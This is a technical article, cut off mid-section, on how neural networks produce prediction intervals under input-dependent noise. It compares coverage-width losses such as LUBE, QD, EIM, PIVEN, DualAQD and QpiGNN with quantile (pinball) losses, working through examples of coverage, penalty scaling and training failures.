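# Prediction intervals from neural networks: interval-specific losses compared with ensembles and Gaussian processes when noise varies with the input

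## What a prediction interval promises when noise varies with the input

A prediction interval has a lower and an upper bound, and a future observation should fall between them with a stated probability, most often 95%. Forecasters of electricity demand, wind speed and machine failure use these intervals because a single predicted number doesn't show how far off it may be. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, describe a machine that a model expects to fail in 60 days. To schedule a repair well, an operator also needs an interval, such as 45 to 65 days with 99% probability.

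One way to produce these intervals is to train a neural network to output both bounds directly, using a loss function designed for that purpose. The main alternatives are ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, and Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The differences between these methods matter most on heteroscedastic data, meaning data whose noise is larger for some inputs than for others. For example, two identical flats in the same block sell for nearly the same price, while two similar country houses may not. An interval of fixed width is then too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others, but it can still pass the most common test of quality.

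### Regression with a neural network

Regression is the task of predicting a number y from an input x, which may itself be a list of numbers. The usual model is

y = f(x) + ε,

where f is an unknown function and ε is noise that averages zero. Noise may come from minor influences that x leaves out, or from a process that is random in itself. If its distribution is the same at every x, the data are homoscedastic. Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray, in *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks*, called constant noise variance an oversimplification as early as 2000, and thought it unlikely in complex real-world problems.

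A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes the input through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The networks in this literature are often tiny by current standards, and Pearce and colleagues mostly used one hidden layer of 50 units. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number computed from the network's outputs and the observed values that is lower for a better fit. The standard loss is squared error. The mean of y at each x minimises it, so a network that fits well under this loss outputs an estimate of f(x).

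Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the loss. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight w and takes a small step downhill,

w ← w − τ · ∂Loss/∂w,

where τ is the step size, or learning rate. The procedure repeats this thousands of times, usually on small random batches of examples. It works only if the slope points towards a better solution, a condition that caused trouble for interval losses for years.

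### The next observation and the mean

A confidence interval concerns f(x), the average outcome at x. A prediction interval concerns the next observation y, which carries noise as well. Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, wrote the difference as an identity. With ŷ(x) for the network's output,

y − ŷ(x) = [f(x) − ŷ(x)] + ε.

The bracketed term is the network's error in estimating the mean, and a confidence interval only has to account for that error. A prediction interval must account for the whole right-hand side, so it always encloses the matching confidence interval and can be much wider. For example, rolling a fair die more times gives a more precise estimate of its mean, 3.5, but the next roll can still land anywhere from 1 to 6.

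### A running example

Pearce and colleagues tested their method on an artificial problem simple enough to solve by hand:

y = 0.3 sin(x) + 0.2ε, with ε normal, mean 0 and variance x⁴.

The training set has 200 inputs drawn uniformly from the range −2 to 2. Since ε has standard deviation x², the noise term 0.2ε has standard deviation 0.2x². There is no noise at x = 0. Beyond about 1.2 in either direction, the standard deviation of the noise is larger than the curve's distance from zero, and the sine wave is hard to see.

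A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The 95% interval computed from the true noise is therefore

0.3 sin(x) ± 1.96 × 0.2x² = 0.3 sin(x) ± 0.392x².

The interval's width is 0.784x², which is about 0.20 at x = 0.5, 0.78 at x = 1 and 3.14 at x = 2. The average of x² over the range is 4/3, so the mean width is about 1.05.

This is the ideal interval for the example. It uses the true distribution of y at each x and contains the next observation with 95% probability at every input. No method working from data can be expected to match it exactly, but it serves as a benchmark. Statisticians often call it the "oracle" interval because it requires knowing the true distribution. *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) defines its oracle interval as the shortest one with the right coverage at each input. For normal noise,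 this is the symmetric interval above. For skewed noise, the shortest interval leaves unequal probabilities outside its two ends, so it differs from the interval that cuts off 2.5% on each side.

### Coverage on average and coverage at each input

The target coverage, 1 − α, is the share of observations that the intervals should contain, so α = 0.05 for a 95% target. Intervals can meet this target in two ways, and much of the disagreement about methods arises because studies measured different ones.

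Marginal coverage is the share of observations inside their intervals, averaged over all inputs. Researchers estimate it on a test set, data that played no part in training, and call the estimate PICP, for prediction interval coverage probability. With bounds Lᵢ and Uᵢ for test case i and n cases in all,

PICP = (number of cases with Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ) / n.

Papers usually report coverage together with the mean prediction interval width (MPIW), the average of Uᵢ − Lᵢ, where Uᵢ and Lᵢ are the upper and lower bounds of the i-th interval. Neither measure is very useful alone, since a method can reach full coverage by making its intervals very wide, or minimize MPIW by shrinking them to zero width.

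Conditional coverage is stricter. It is the probability that the interval contains the observation at one given input:

P( L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x) | x ).

The ideal interval has 95% conditional coverage at every x, so its marginal coverage is also 95%. But an interval can have 95% marginal coverage without having 95% conditional coverage at every x, as the running example shows. Suppose a method predicts the curve 0.3 sin(x) exactly but puts a band of constant width around it. A half-width of about 0.82 gives this band 95% marginal coverage. The table compares this band with the ideal interval.

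| x | Noise standard deviation | Ideal width | Constant width | Conditional coverage of the constant band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.64 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 1.64 | above 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.76 | 1.64 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.14 | 1.64 | 69% |

At x = 0.5 the constant band is about eight times as wide as it needs to be. At x = 2 it misses nearly a third of observations, six times the intended rate. You cannot detect either problem from a PICP of 0.95 on a large test set. The mean width of 1.64 is a hint, because it is more than 50% above the ideal 1.05, but on real data nobody knows the ideal width.

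Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, make the same point with a flat function and varying noise. Their constant-width interval, aimed at 68% coverage, captured 65% of the observations but was wrong for most individual inputs. The same problem occurs when the width comes from a model's errors on held-out data. In a synthetic task whose noise grows with x, *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) found that such intervals had correct marginal coverage but were too wide at low x and too narrow at high x. Papadopoulos and colleagues had already acknowledged that PICP, the measure they used, does not account for local quality.

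Which cases the intervals miss can matter a great deal. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them, right for everyone else, and still be right for exactly 95% of patients overall.

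No method can guarantee conditional coverage from data alone. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that a method guaranteeing conditional coverage for every possible distribution must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except at values of x that have positive probability. This is because, without some assumption of smoothness, the distribution of y could change abruptly at the input in question, and a finite sample might not show the change.

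Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to issue intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage. The misses are then at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fell in one such group, they would be no more than 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can achieve an essentially smaller expected width than this kind of construction.

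A method that comes close to the ideal interval does so because its assumptions, for instance that noise changes gradually with x or is normally distributed, suit the data. Some methods guarantee marginal coverage under weak conditions, but this makes coverage right on average and "not necessarily for each individual" (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*). Conditional coverage is also hard to measure, because a real test set seldom has more than one observation at any given input.

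### Noise variance and model uncertainty

The ideal interval allows only for noise because f is known. A network has to estimate f from a finite sample, so a sound interval must also allow for errors in that estimate.

Noise variance, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the scatter that remains however much data one collects. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the fitted function, which shrinks as data accumulate. Pearce and colleagues attribute it to a network that cannot represent f, an unrepresentative training sample, and weights that the data do not fully determine. Most neural network researchers ignore the first source, arguing that a large enough network can approximate nearly any function.

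Written as variances at a given input, the two parts add up:

σ²(total) = σ²(model) + σ²(noise).

This sum is correct only if the two errors are uncorrelated, because the variance of their total otherwise includes twice their covariance. Papadopoulos and colleagues and Pearce and colleagues both assume independence, which is a stronger condition. That is reasonable when the new observation's noise is independent of the training data, on which the network's error depends. It is less safe for a time series in which one day's disturbance carries over into the next, because the training data then contain part of the noise in the value to be predicted.

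The law of total variance gives a related formula that needs no such assumption. For a collection of plausible models, each with its own mean and variance for y at x, the variance of the combined prediction equals the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) calls these two terms aleatoric and epistemic. The split is exact, but it describes only the models, so if they all share the same mistake, their means agree and the epistemic term is small. The paper also notes that variances alone are an incomplete summary, which matters when y can cluster around two separate values.

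Model uncertainty widens a prediction interval most where noise is low. In the running example, suppose the fitted curve has a standard error of 0.05 everywhere. At x = 2, adding the model variance of 0.0025 to the noise variance of 0.64 increases the width of a 95% interval only from 3.136 to 3.142. At x = 0.2, where the noise standard deviation is only 0.008, the width has to increase from 0.03 to about 0.20, more than sixfold.

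Uncertainty about the weights also matters where data are scarce. In *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues studied generalised linear regression models, which are simpler than neural networks. They found that in regions with plenty of data, the variance due to uncertain weights can fall roughly in inverse proportion to the density of the data. The noise variance is itself an estimate, and Pearce and colleagues remark that researchers do not generally consider the uncertainty in it.

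### From error bars to trained bounds

Interval methods for neural networks date from the early 1990s. In *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, Paass (1992) applied the bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. In 1994, Nix and Weigend's *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* added a second output to the network, so that it predicted a noise variance at each input as well as a mean. They trained it by gradient descent on a likelihood that assumed normal noise. On artificial data with 1,000 training points, 94.6% of new observations fell within two predicted standard deviations, compared with 95.4% for the true standard deviations. Their method assumed that the fitted mean was correct. Heskes dropped that assumption in 1996 by training 25 networks on bootstrap resamples of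 50 points and adding the spread of their predictions to the noise estimate. His intervals, aimed at 68%, covered 65% of test points, while a simpler procedure that ignored model uncertainty covered 58%. He attributed most of the improvement to another change, estimating noise from errors on points left out of training. All these methods estimate variances first and then derive an interval. Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues moved to training the bounds themselves in 2011. In *Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method for Construction of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals*, they gave a network two outputs, one per bound, and a loss built from interval width and coverage. They believed gradient descent could not minimise this loss, so they used simulated annealing, a form of guided random search. Pearce and colleagues showed that belief to be wrong in 2018. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts*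 (2026) now treats training on width and coverage as an established family of methods, and new variants still appear. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026), for example, trains a network to output a prediction and its bounds, and to abstain on some inputs.

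## Training a network to output bounds by trading coverage against width

An interval network differs from an ordinary regression network only in its last layer, which has one output unit for the lower bound L(x) and one for the upper bound U(x). This design does not guarantee that L is below U. The training data contain no target bounds, because each example pairs an input with a single observed value y. Training therefore relies entirely on the loss, which must score the bounds using only the observations.

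Coverage-width losses combine the two quantities that researchers already used to grade finished intervals, coverage and mean width. Pearce and colleagues state the aim as a constrained problem, which is to minimize mean width while keeping coverage (PICP) at or above 1 − α. Gradient descent minimizes a single number, so each loss in this family has to combine the two quantities into one value. The early attempts show that this is easy to do badly.

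### The 2011 loss and its zero-width minimum

Khosravi and colleagues named their 2011 method LUBE, for lower upper bound estimation. Its loss, in the notation of Pearce and colleagues, multiplies width by a factor that depends on coverage:

Loss(LUBE) = (MPIW / r) × [1 + exp(λ × max(0, (1 − α) − PICP))]

Here r is the range of the observed values, and λ is a positive constant that sets how heavily the loss penalizes coverage below the target. When coverage is at or above the target, the exponential equals 1 and the factor is 2. Below the target, the factor grows quickly as coverage falls. One advantage of multiplying is that neither part can dominate the other merely because their scales differ.

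It also makes useless intervals a global minimum of the loss. Coverage cannot fall below zero, so the factor cannot exceed 1 + exp(λ(1 − α)), which is about 13,000 with λ = 10 and a 95% target. If a network sets U equal to L at every input, the mean width is zero and so is the loss. The loss cannot go any lower as long as U is never below L. This minimum is also easy to reach, because once the intervals are so narrow that they contain almost nothing, halving their width again halves the loss. Pearce and colleagues found that networks occasionally ended up there in practice.

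### Deriving the quality-driven loss

Pearce and colleagues replaced this hand-designed factor with one that they derived from probability. Their quality-driven loss, QD for short, starts by recording whether each interval in a batch of n examples contains its observation:

kᵢ = 1 if Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ, and kᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The number of captured observations is c, the sum of the kᵢ, and PICP is c/n. If the intervals have the right coverage, each kᵢ behaves like the toss of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability 1 − α. If the tosses are also independent, c follows a binomial distribution:

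P(c) = [n! / (c! (n − c)!)] × (1 − α)ᶜ × αⁿ⁻ᶜ

Independence can fail for nearby examples, because a bound that is badly placed in one region misses all the examples there. Pearce and colleagues believe it holds well enough in a batch drawn at random from the whole training set.

The factorials are inconvenient to compute with, so the next step replaces the binomial with a normal distribution that has the same mean, n(1 − α), and the same variance, nα(1 − α). Taking the negative logarithm and dropping constants leaves

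(c − n(1 − α))² / (nα(1 − α)) = [n / (α(1 − α))] × ((1 − α) − PICP)².

Pearce and colleagues call the approximation mild for batches of more than about 50. That is optimistic for a 95% target, because a batch of 50 then has only 2.5 expected misses and the true distribution is clearly skewed. The error matters little, though, because the formula is only used to guide training.

The expression penalises coverage above the target as much as coverage below it. The constraint requires only coverage of at least 1 − α, so Pearce and colleagues keep the penalty for a shortfall and set it to zero otherwise. This change departs from the likelihood they started with.

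The remaining ingredient is width. Pearce and colleagues average it only over the intervals that contain their observation:

MPIW(capt) = Σ kᵢ(Uᵢ − Lᵢ) / c

The reason is that an interval that already misses its observation should get no encouragement to shrink further. Adding the two parts gives the complete loss:

Loss(QD) = MPIW(capt) + λ × [n / (α(1 − α))] × max(0, (1 − α) − PICP)²

Because the loss adds the width and coverage terms instead of multiplying them, a network can no longer bring it to zero by shrinking its intervals to zero width. Such intervals contain almost none of the observations, so they incur a large coverage penalty. For a batch of 100 and a 95% coverage target, the penalty at zero coverage is 1,900λ.

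Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation*, criticize counting only captured widths because all the intervals come from the same weights, so shrinking the captured ones can shrink the others too. They also consider the start of training, when the intervals may capture nothing. In their example, the observation is 24 and the bounds are 0.1 and 0.2, so the captured width is zero, its lowest possible value, even though the interval is far from the observation. The coverage penalty is still high, so the total loss is not at its minimum. The discussion of the softened loss below covers whether gradient descent can act on that penalty.

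### What a shortfall costs

Leaving out the weight λ, the penalty is the squared shortfall in coverage multiplied by n / (α(1 − α)). For a batch of 100 and a 95% target, that factor is 100 / 0.0475, or about 2,105. If the intervals capture 90 observations, the shortfall is 0.05 and the penalty is 2,105 × 0.0025, or about 5.3. If they capture 94, the shortfall is 0.01, a fifth as large, and the penalty is about 0.2, a twenty-fifth as large.

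When true coverage is 95%, PICP varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/n), here about 0.022. The penalty is the square of the shortfall measured in these standard deviations. Coverage of 0.90 is about 2.3 standard deviations short, so the penalty is about 5.3. The same shortfall in a batch of 400 would give a penalty of about 21, because it is much less likely to be due to chance. Pearce and colleagues therefore argue that λ can stay the same when the batch size or target coverage changes.

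Because of this scaling, the expected penalty is about λ/2 at any batch size, even when the intervals have exactly the right coverage, 1 − α, over the whole population. The expected squared deviation of PICP from the target is then its variance, α(1 − α)/n, and multiplying by n / (α(1 − α)) cancels n and gives exactly 1. Only batches that fall short of the target incur the penalty, and by the symmetry of the normal approximation, they contribute half of this value.

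The exact binomial calculation for a batch of 100 gives a slightly higher figure, 0.55λ. About 38% of batches contain more than five misses, and the other batches can't offset their penalties because a penalty is never negative. Raising true coverage to 97% cuts the expected penalty tenfold, to about 0.055λ, and with normal noise this requires intervals only 11% wider. At λ = 15, the value that Pearce and colleagues used for most of their datasets, the penalty falls from about 8.3 to 0.8. On a target scaled to unit variance, a 95% interval is seldom much wider than 4, so the extra width adds at most about 0.4 to the loss. The formula therefore pushes coverage on the training data above the target. Coverage on new data can still be lower, because a network can overfit its bounds to the training examples.

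### Why gradient descent cannot follow a count

Khosravi and colleagues described their loss as "nonlinear, complex, and non-differentiable", and later users of LUBE turned to genetic algorithms, particle swarms and other gradient-free searches. Pearce and colleagues agree with only part of this description. Most losses are nonlinear, and software differentiates complicated ones automatically. Isolated points without a derivative are not a serious obstacle either, since the ReLU, the most common unit in modern networks, has no derivative at zero and trains well.

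Moving a bound by a tiny amount almost never changes which observations fall inside their intervals, so the count c stays the same and the slope of the coverage penalty is zero almost everywhere. The width does change, so gradient descent gets a slope only from the width term, which always favours narrower intervals.

Pearce and colleagues show this with ten observations at the same input, x = 1. Their network has two weights, no hidden layer and no constant terms, so each bound is a weight times x. They fix the lower bound at 0.15 and train only the weight for the upper bound U. With α = 0.2, the interval should capture eight of the ten observations, and the best upper bound is 0.9. Ten evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 1.0 fit this description, because the interval from 0.15 to 0.9 captures the eight values from 0.2 to 0.9. The factor n / (α(1 − α)) is now 10/0.16, or 62.5, which gives the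 following losses.

| Upper bound U | Observations captured | Penalty | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 8 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 7 | 0.625λ | +1 |
| 0.7 to just under 0.8 | 6 | 2.5λ | +1 |
| 0.6 to just under 0.7 | 5 | 5.625λ | +1 |

The loss is lowest at U = 0.9 for any λ above 0.16. If training starts at U = 0.95, however, the slope is +1, so gradient descent lowers U. When U passes 0.9, the loss jumps by 0.625λ, but the jump happens at a single point, where no step lands. Below 0.9 the slope is again +1, so U keeps falling past further jumps.

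The remedy is to replace the hard count with a smooth one. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises gradually from 0 to 1, and Pearce and colleagues use two of them to soften the capture indicator:

kᵢ(soft) = σ(s(yᵢ − Lᵢ)) × σ(s(Uᵢ − yᵢ))

The softening factor s sets how sharply the soft count changes at each bound. Pearce and colleagues used s = 160 throughout their benchmark experiments, with targets scaled to unit variance. At that setting, an observation exactly on a bound counts as half captured, one 0.014 outside counts as about 0.1, and one 0.014 inside counts as about 0.9. Moving a bound slightly outward therefore raises the soft count slightly, which gives the penalty a slope.

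Only the coverage penalty uses the soft indicator. The width term keeps the hard one because, as *Selective Prediction Intervals* explains, an interval that misses its target must contribute exactly zero to the width. Otherwise, the loss would still push that interval to shrink.

In the toy problem, softening works as intended near the optimum. At U = 0.9 the penalty's slope is about −25λ, which outweighs the width's slope of +1, so U settles slightly above 0.9. At U = 0.85 no observation is close to the bound, and the penalty's slope is only about −0.13λ. With λ = 15 that is still enough to raise U. With λ = 5 it is not, and U would fall until it settled just above 0.8, capturing seven observations instead of eight. Even a problem with one trainable weight can therefore have a false minimum, and whether training gets stuck there depends on both λ and s. The toy network also shows the limits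 of a single model, since it would output an upper bound of 1.8 at x = 2, where it has no training data. Pearce and colleagues train several networks partly to expose such extrapolations.

Softening does not solve the problem Morales and Sheppard raised about intervals that capture nothing. The sigmoid's slope falls from a peak of 40 at the bound to about 0.00002 at a distance of 0.1, and at a distance of 1 it is zero to the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The coverage penalty therefore does not move an interval that starts far from its observation, however large the penalty is.

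### Later losses and what each one changes

Su, Ting and Ansel (2018), in *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization*, removed the penalty altogether. Their method, EIM, forces every batch to meet the target and then lets training reduce the width. For each example it computes how much the interval would have to stretch about its centre to just reach the observation:

kᵢ = |Uᵢ + Lᵢ − 2yᵢ| / |Uᵢ − Lᵢ|

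If the interval runs from 2 to 6 and the observation is 7, for example, then kᵢ = 6/4 = 1.5. Stretching the interval by this factor, to run from 1 to 7, just captures the observation. (This kᵢ is not the capture indicator of the QD loss.) For a 95% target, EIM sorts the factors in the batch and takes the one at the 95th percentile. Stretching every interval in the batch by that factor makes exactly 95% of them contain their observations. The loss is the total width after stretching.

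If the exact percentile is used, a single example in each batch determines the stretching factor, and the gradient passes only through that example's factor. Su and colleagues therefore average the factors within 1 to 3 percentage points of the target percentile. They also recommend larger batches than other methods need, because the percentile is unstable in small batches.

EIM has no λ, and collapsing the intervals to zero width brings no advantage. If all the intervals become half as wide, the expansion factor doubles and the loss stays the same. The loss therefore depends on where the intervals are centred and on their relative widths, which matter when noise varies with the input, but not on their overall scale. A final step must set that scale by stretching or shrinking all the intervals until they reach the target coverage on held-out data.

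Simhayev, Katz and Rokach (2020), in *PIVEN*, kept the QD approach and added a point prediction. Users of interval networks had usually taken the middle of the interval as the best single guess, which is a poor choice when the noise is skewed. PIVEN, which later went by the name IPIV, has a third output v(x) between 0 and 1 that places the prediction somewhere between the bounds:

ŷ(x) = v(x) U(x) + (1 − v(x)) L(x)

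The total loss is β times the interval loss plus 1 − β times an ordinary regression loss on ŷ, with β = 0.5 by default. When Simhayev and colleagues varied β on a sine curve, β = 0.99 gave the most accurate intervals and the least accurate predictions, and β = 0.1 did the opposite.

The prediction ŷ also helps train the bounds. Its error counts for every example, including those whose intervals miss the observation. Because ŷ is a mixture of the two bounds, the regression loss pulls them towards an observation far outside the interval, where the sigmoids have no slope. Simhayev and colleagues make a related argument for including ŷ, because a loss that measures width only on captured examples can overfit to that subset.

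PIVEN also changes the scale of the penalty, multiplying the squared shortfall by λ√n instead of the QD formula's λn / (α(1 − α)), yet both papers usually set λ = 15. For a batch of 100 and a 95% target, the multiplier excluding λ is 10 in PIVEN and 2,105 in QD. With PIVEN's version, the expected penalty at exact target coverage is only about 0.04, and the push towards extra coverage almost disappears.

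Pearce and colleagues also appear to have used a much weaker penalty in their experiments than their formula implies. On the Boston housing data, their intervals covered 92% of test cases on average, and the reported loss was only 0.17 higher than the mean width. With λ = 15 and about 50 test houses, the printed formula would have made that difference more than 10. A value of λ copied from one paper into another paper's formula could therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

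Morales and Sheppard's DualAQD adjusts λ during training and uses two networks. The first learns an ordinary prediction ŷ by squared error. The second learns the bounds, starting from the first network's weights in every layer but the last. The width term is the average of |U − y| + |y − L|, which equals the interval's width when the observation is captured and grows with the observation's distance from the interval when it is missed. In the example with the observation at 24 and bounds at 0.1 and 0.2, the term equals 47.7, so it pulls the bounds strongly toward the observation.

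DualAQD does not count captures in the loss at all. Its second term is

exp(ξ − dᵤ) + exp(ξ − dₗ),

where ξ is the largest prediction error in the batch, and dᵤ and dₗ are the average distances from the observations to the upper and lower bounds. The term is large unless the bounds lie further out, on average, than the worst error. Coverage enters only through the weight on this term, which starts at 1 and changes after each pass through the training data:

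λ ← λ + η × ((1 − α) − PICP)

λ rises when coverage on the training set is too low, which widens the intervals, and falls when coverage is too high. The user still has to choose the step η, and Morales and Sheppard searched over five values from 0.001 to 0.1. Even at 0.1, λ changes slowly, rising by 0.005 per pass if coverage stays at 90%. Because coverage can be higher on the training set than on new data, the final weights come from the pass with the narrowest intervals among those that reached at least 95% coverage on validation data. If no pass reached 95%, they come from the one with the highest validation coverage.

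Because ξ depends on the largest error in a batch, one example from a noisy region raises it for every other example in a random batch, making intervals in low-noise regions wider than necessary. DualAQD therefore sorts the training examples by their current interval width before dividing them into batches, so that low-noise examples are grouped together.

The most recent of these designs is QpiGNN, from Park, Song and Lim (2026), in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*. A graph neural network makes a prediction for each node of a network, such as a web page or a road junction, by combining the node's own data with its neighbours'. QpiGNN outputs a centre ŷ and a half-width d instead of two separate bounds. A function that is always positive produces d, so the bounds ŷ − d and ŷ + d cannot cross. The price is that every interval is symmetric about its centre,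 even where the noise is skewed. The loss is

(PICP − (1 − α))² + average miss distance + λ × MPIW,

where the miss distance is how far an observation lies outside its interval, or zero if it lies inside. Here λ multiplies the width, so a larger value gives narrower intervals, the reverse of its effect in QD. The coverage term also penalises coverage above the target.

In the published algorithm, however, PICP is a hard count. As in the toy problem, it has no slope, so the first term cannot guide gradient descent, which leaves only the miss distance and the width to guide it. Park and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target as the number of nodes grows, but their proof assumes much of what a user would want to know, that the predicted half-widths approach the correct ones.

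| Loss | What it counts as width | What keeps coverage up | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUBE | Mean width of all intervals | Exponential factor that multiplies the width | λ |
| QD | Mean width of capturing intervals | Squared shortfall × n/(α(1 − α)) | λ, s |
| EIM | Total width after stretching | Stretching each batch to the target | Batch size, percentile window |
| PIVEN / IPIV | Mean width of capturing intervals | Squared shortfall × √n | λ, s, β |
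| DualAQD | Distances from the bounds to the observation | Exponential term with a self-adjusting weight | η |
| QpiGNN | Mean width of all intervals | Miss distance and squared deviation from the target | λ (on width) |

*Beyond Point Forecasts* describes another related method, DeepPIPE, which adds a point-forecast error to the loss and predicts several time steps ahead. According to the survey, the drawbacks of both QD and DeepPIPE are that they add settings to tune and have non-convex objectives, so training can settle in a minimum that is not the best one.

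### Trouble in training

Pearce and colleagues reported that their interval networks needed a lower learning rate than a deep ensemble, whose networks each predict a mean and a variance, and were more sensitive to how quickly that rate decayed. As a result, the interval networks took two to ten times as many passes through the data. Besides λ, Pearce and colleagues tuned the learning rate, its decay, the number of passes and the spread of the initial weights. This sensitivity makes it harder to dismiss the belief, held for seven years, that gradient descent could not train such networks.

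One explanation is the shape of the softened count. With s = 160, only observations within about 0.03 of a bound contribute much to the coverage penalty's gradient. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a batch of 100 contains on average fewer than one such observation near either bound of a 95% interval. At every step, the width term pushes each interval that contains its observation to narrow, while the coverage penalty produces large opposing gradients only rarely. Large steps can then shrink the intervals too far between these gradients, or make them too wide when one occurs.

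Choosing λ adds to the difficulty. Width is measured in the units of the predicted variable and coverage has no units, so a given λ has less effect on noisy data, where intervals have to be wide. The squared penalty is also nearly flat close to the target coverage, so with a small λ, training narrows the intervals until coverage is slightly too low. The values Pearce and colleagues chose mostly fit this explanation. They used 4 and 6 for two datasets with very narrow intervals, on ship propulsion and yacht design, and 30 and 40 for two with wide ones, on wine quality and protein structure. As an exception, they used the standard 15 for a dataset of song release years, even though it had the widest intervals.

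Morales and Sheppard found a much greater sensitivity to the weight when they ran QD for comparison. A weight of 0.021 produced coverage below 40%, while a weight of 0.02105, about a quarter of one percent larger, produced intervals that were too wide. They ended up choosing the weight by hand.

Their set-up put QD at a disadvantage, though. On all but the two largest datasets they used batches of 16, well below the 50 or so that the derivation assumes. In a batch of 16, a single miss lowers coverage to 93.75%, so reaching 95% requires capturing every point. They also applied their batch sorting to every method, which violates QD's assumption that batches are drawn at random, although they report that in preliminary runs the sorting either helped the other methods or made no significant difference. Their result shows how badly QD can perform under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence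 of how QD performs under the conditions it was designed for.

QpiGNN also has a threshold. When Park and colleagues tested it on random graphs with a 90% target, coverage stayed at 96% or more until λ reached about 0.5 and then fell rapidly. Increasing the half-width by one unit adds 2λ to the loss through the width term and reduces the miss distance by at most 1, so once λ exceeds 0.5, these two terms always favour a narrower interval. This arithmetic would also predict falling coverage well before that point, which the experiment did not show, so it can only be part of the explanation.

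Su and colleagues found that EIM could diverge early in training. They prevented this by first using squared error to train the network to output a band of fixed width around each observation. The bounds then start near the observations, with the lower bound below the upper, when training switches to the EIM loss.

Another way of easing into training, leaving out the coverage penalty at first, proved harmful. *Selective Prediction Intervals* builds on the IPIV loss and adds outputs that decide when to abstain. The paper reports an attempt to let these outputs settle first by switching off the coverage penalty for roughly the first 20% of training. In a non-trivial fraction of runs, the upper bound had fallen below the lower one by the end of that phase and stayed there after the penalty was switched on. The paper concludes that the penalty "is what makes the interval well ordered in the first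 place", rather than only a constraint on intervals that are already valid. The final method applies every penalty from the first pass. It also caps the learning rate at 0.005, because the higher rates used for IPIV made the expanded loss unstable.

Without the coverage penalty, the width term keeps pulling the bounds of each capturing interval together, and a step can carry them past each other. Once crossed, they tend to stay crossed. No observation can lie above L and below U when U is the smaller of the two, so the hard indicator is zero and so is the width term. The soft indicator hardly helps. If the bounds have crossed by 0.1, an observation midway between them has a soft count of about one ten-millionth and a similarly small slope. The point prediction cannot restore the order either, because a mixture of two bounds is the same whichever of them is called the upper one.

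## Quantile and interval-score losses, and which intervals each loss favours

Coverage-width losses count captured observations over a whole batch, so they need a softened count and a weight λ. Quantile regression needs neither; it scores each example separately and trains each bound to estimate a quantile, the value that y falls below with a chosen probability. *Beyond Point Forecasts* lists the two approaches as separate families. When noise varies with the input, they also target different intervals, however much data there is.

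### Pinball loss

Suppose a network outputs a number m as its estimate of the quantile at level q. The pinball loss, which Koenker and Bassett brought to regression in 1978, is

ρ(y, m) = q(y − m) if y ≥ m, and (1 − q)(m − y) if y < m.

At q = 0.975, an observation one unit above m adds 0.975 to the loss, and an observation one unit below it adds 0.025. The loss is therefore lowest when m is high enough that few observations lie above it.

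Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2019), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, show by differentiation exactly how high that is. Let F(m) be the probability that y is below m at a given input. Raising m slightly adds to the loss at a rate of 1 − q for every observation below m, and reduces it at a rate of q for every observation above. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − q)F(m) − q(1 − F(m)) = F(m) − q.

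This slope is zero where F(m) = q, which defines the q-quantile. It is negative below that point and positive above it, so the q-quantile minimises the expected loss. With q = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the median minimises its expected value.

For a 95% interval, a network outputs a lower bound L and an upper bound U. Its training loss is the sum of the pinball loss for L at q = 0.025 and the pinball loss for U at q = 0.975. The result is an equal-tailed interval, with 2.5% of observations below it and 2.5% above. If the noise is normal, as in the running example, this is also the ideal interval.

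Training is easier than with a coverage count because the loss for a single example has a slope of either −q or 1 − q, however far the observation is from the bound. An interval that starts far from its observations therefore still moves towards them, and bounds that have crossed still move back to their proper places.

Training minimises the loss averaged over all inputs, which is a weaker condition than minimising it at each one. Grillo, Han and Werpachowska (2023) worked out the difference in *Prediction interval for neural network models using weighted asymmetric loss functions*. If the network can add a constant to its output, as most can, then at the minimum F(m) equals q on average over the inputs. Correct coverage at each input also requires a network flexible enough to reach the minimum at every x separately. For example, a network that could only shift the curve 0.3 sin(x) up or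 down would end at the constant-width band described earlier, which has the right coverage only on average. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the pinball pair gives 95% coverage at every input.

### The interval score is the same loss

The interval score, or Winkler score, looks more like a coverage-width loss because it contains the width explicitly:

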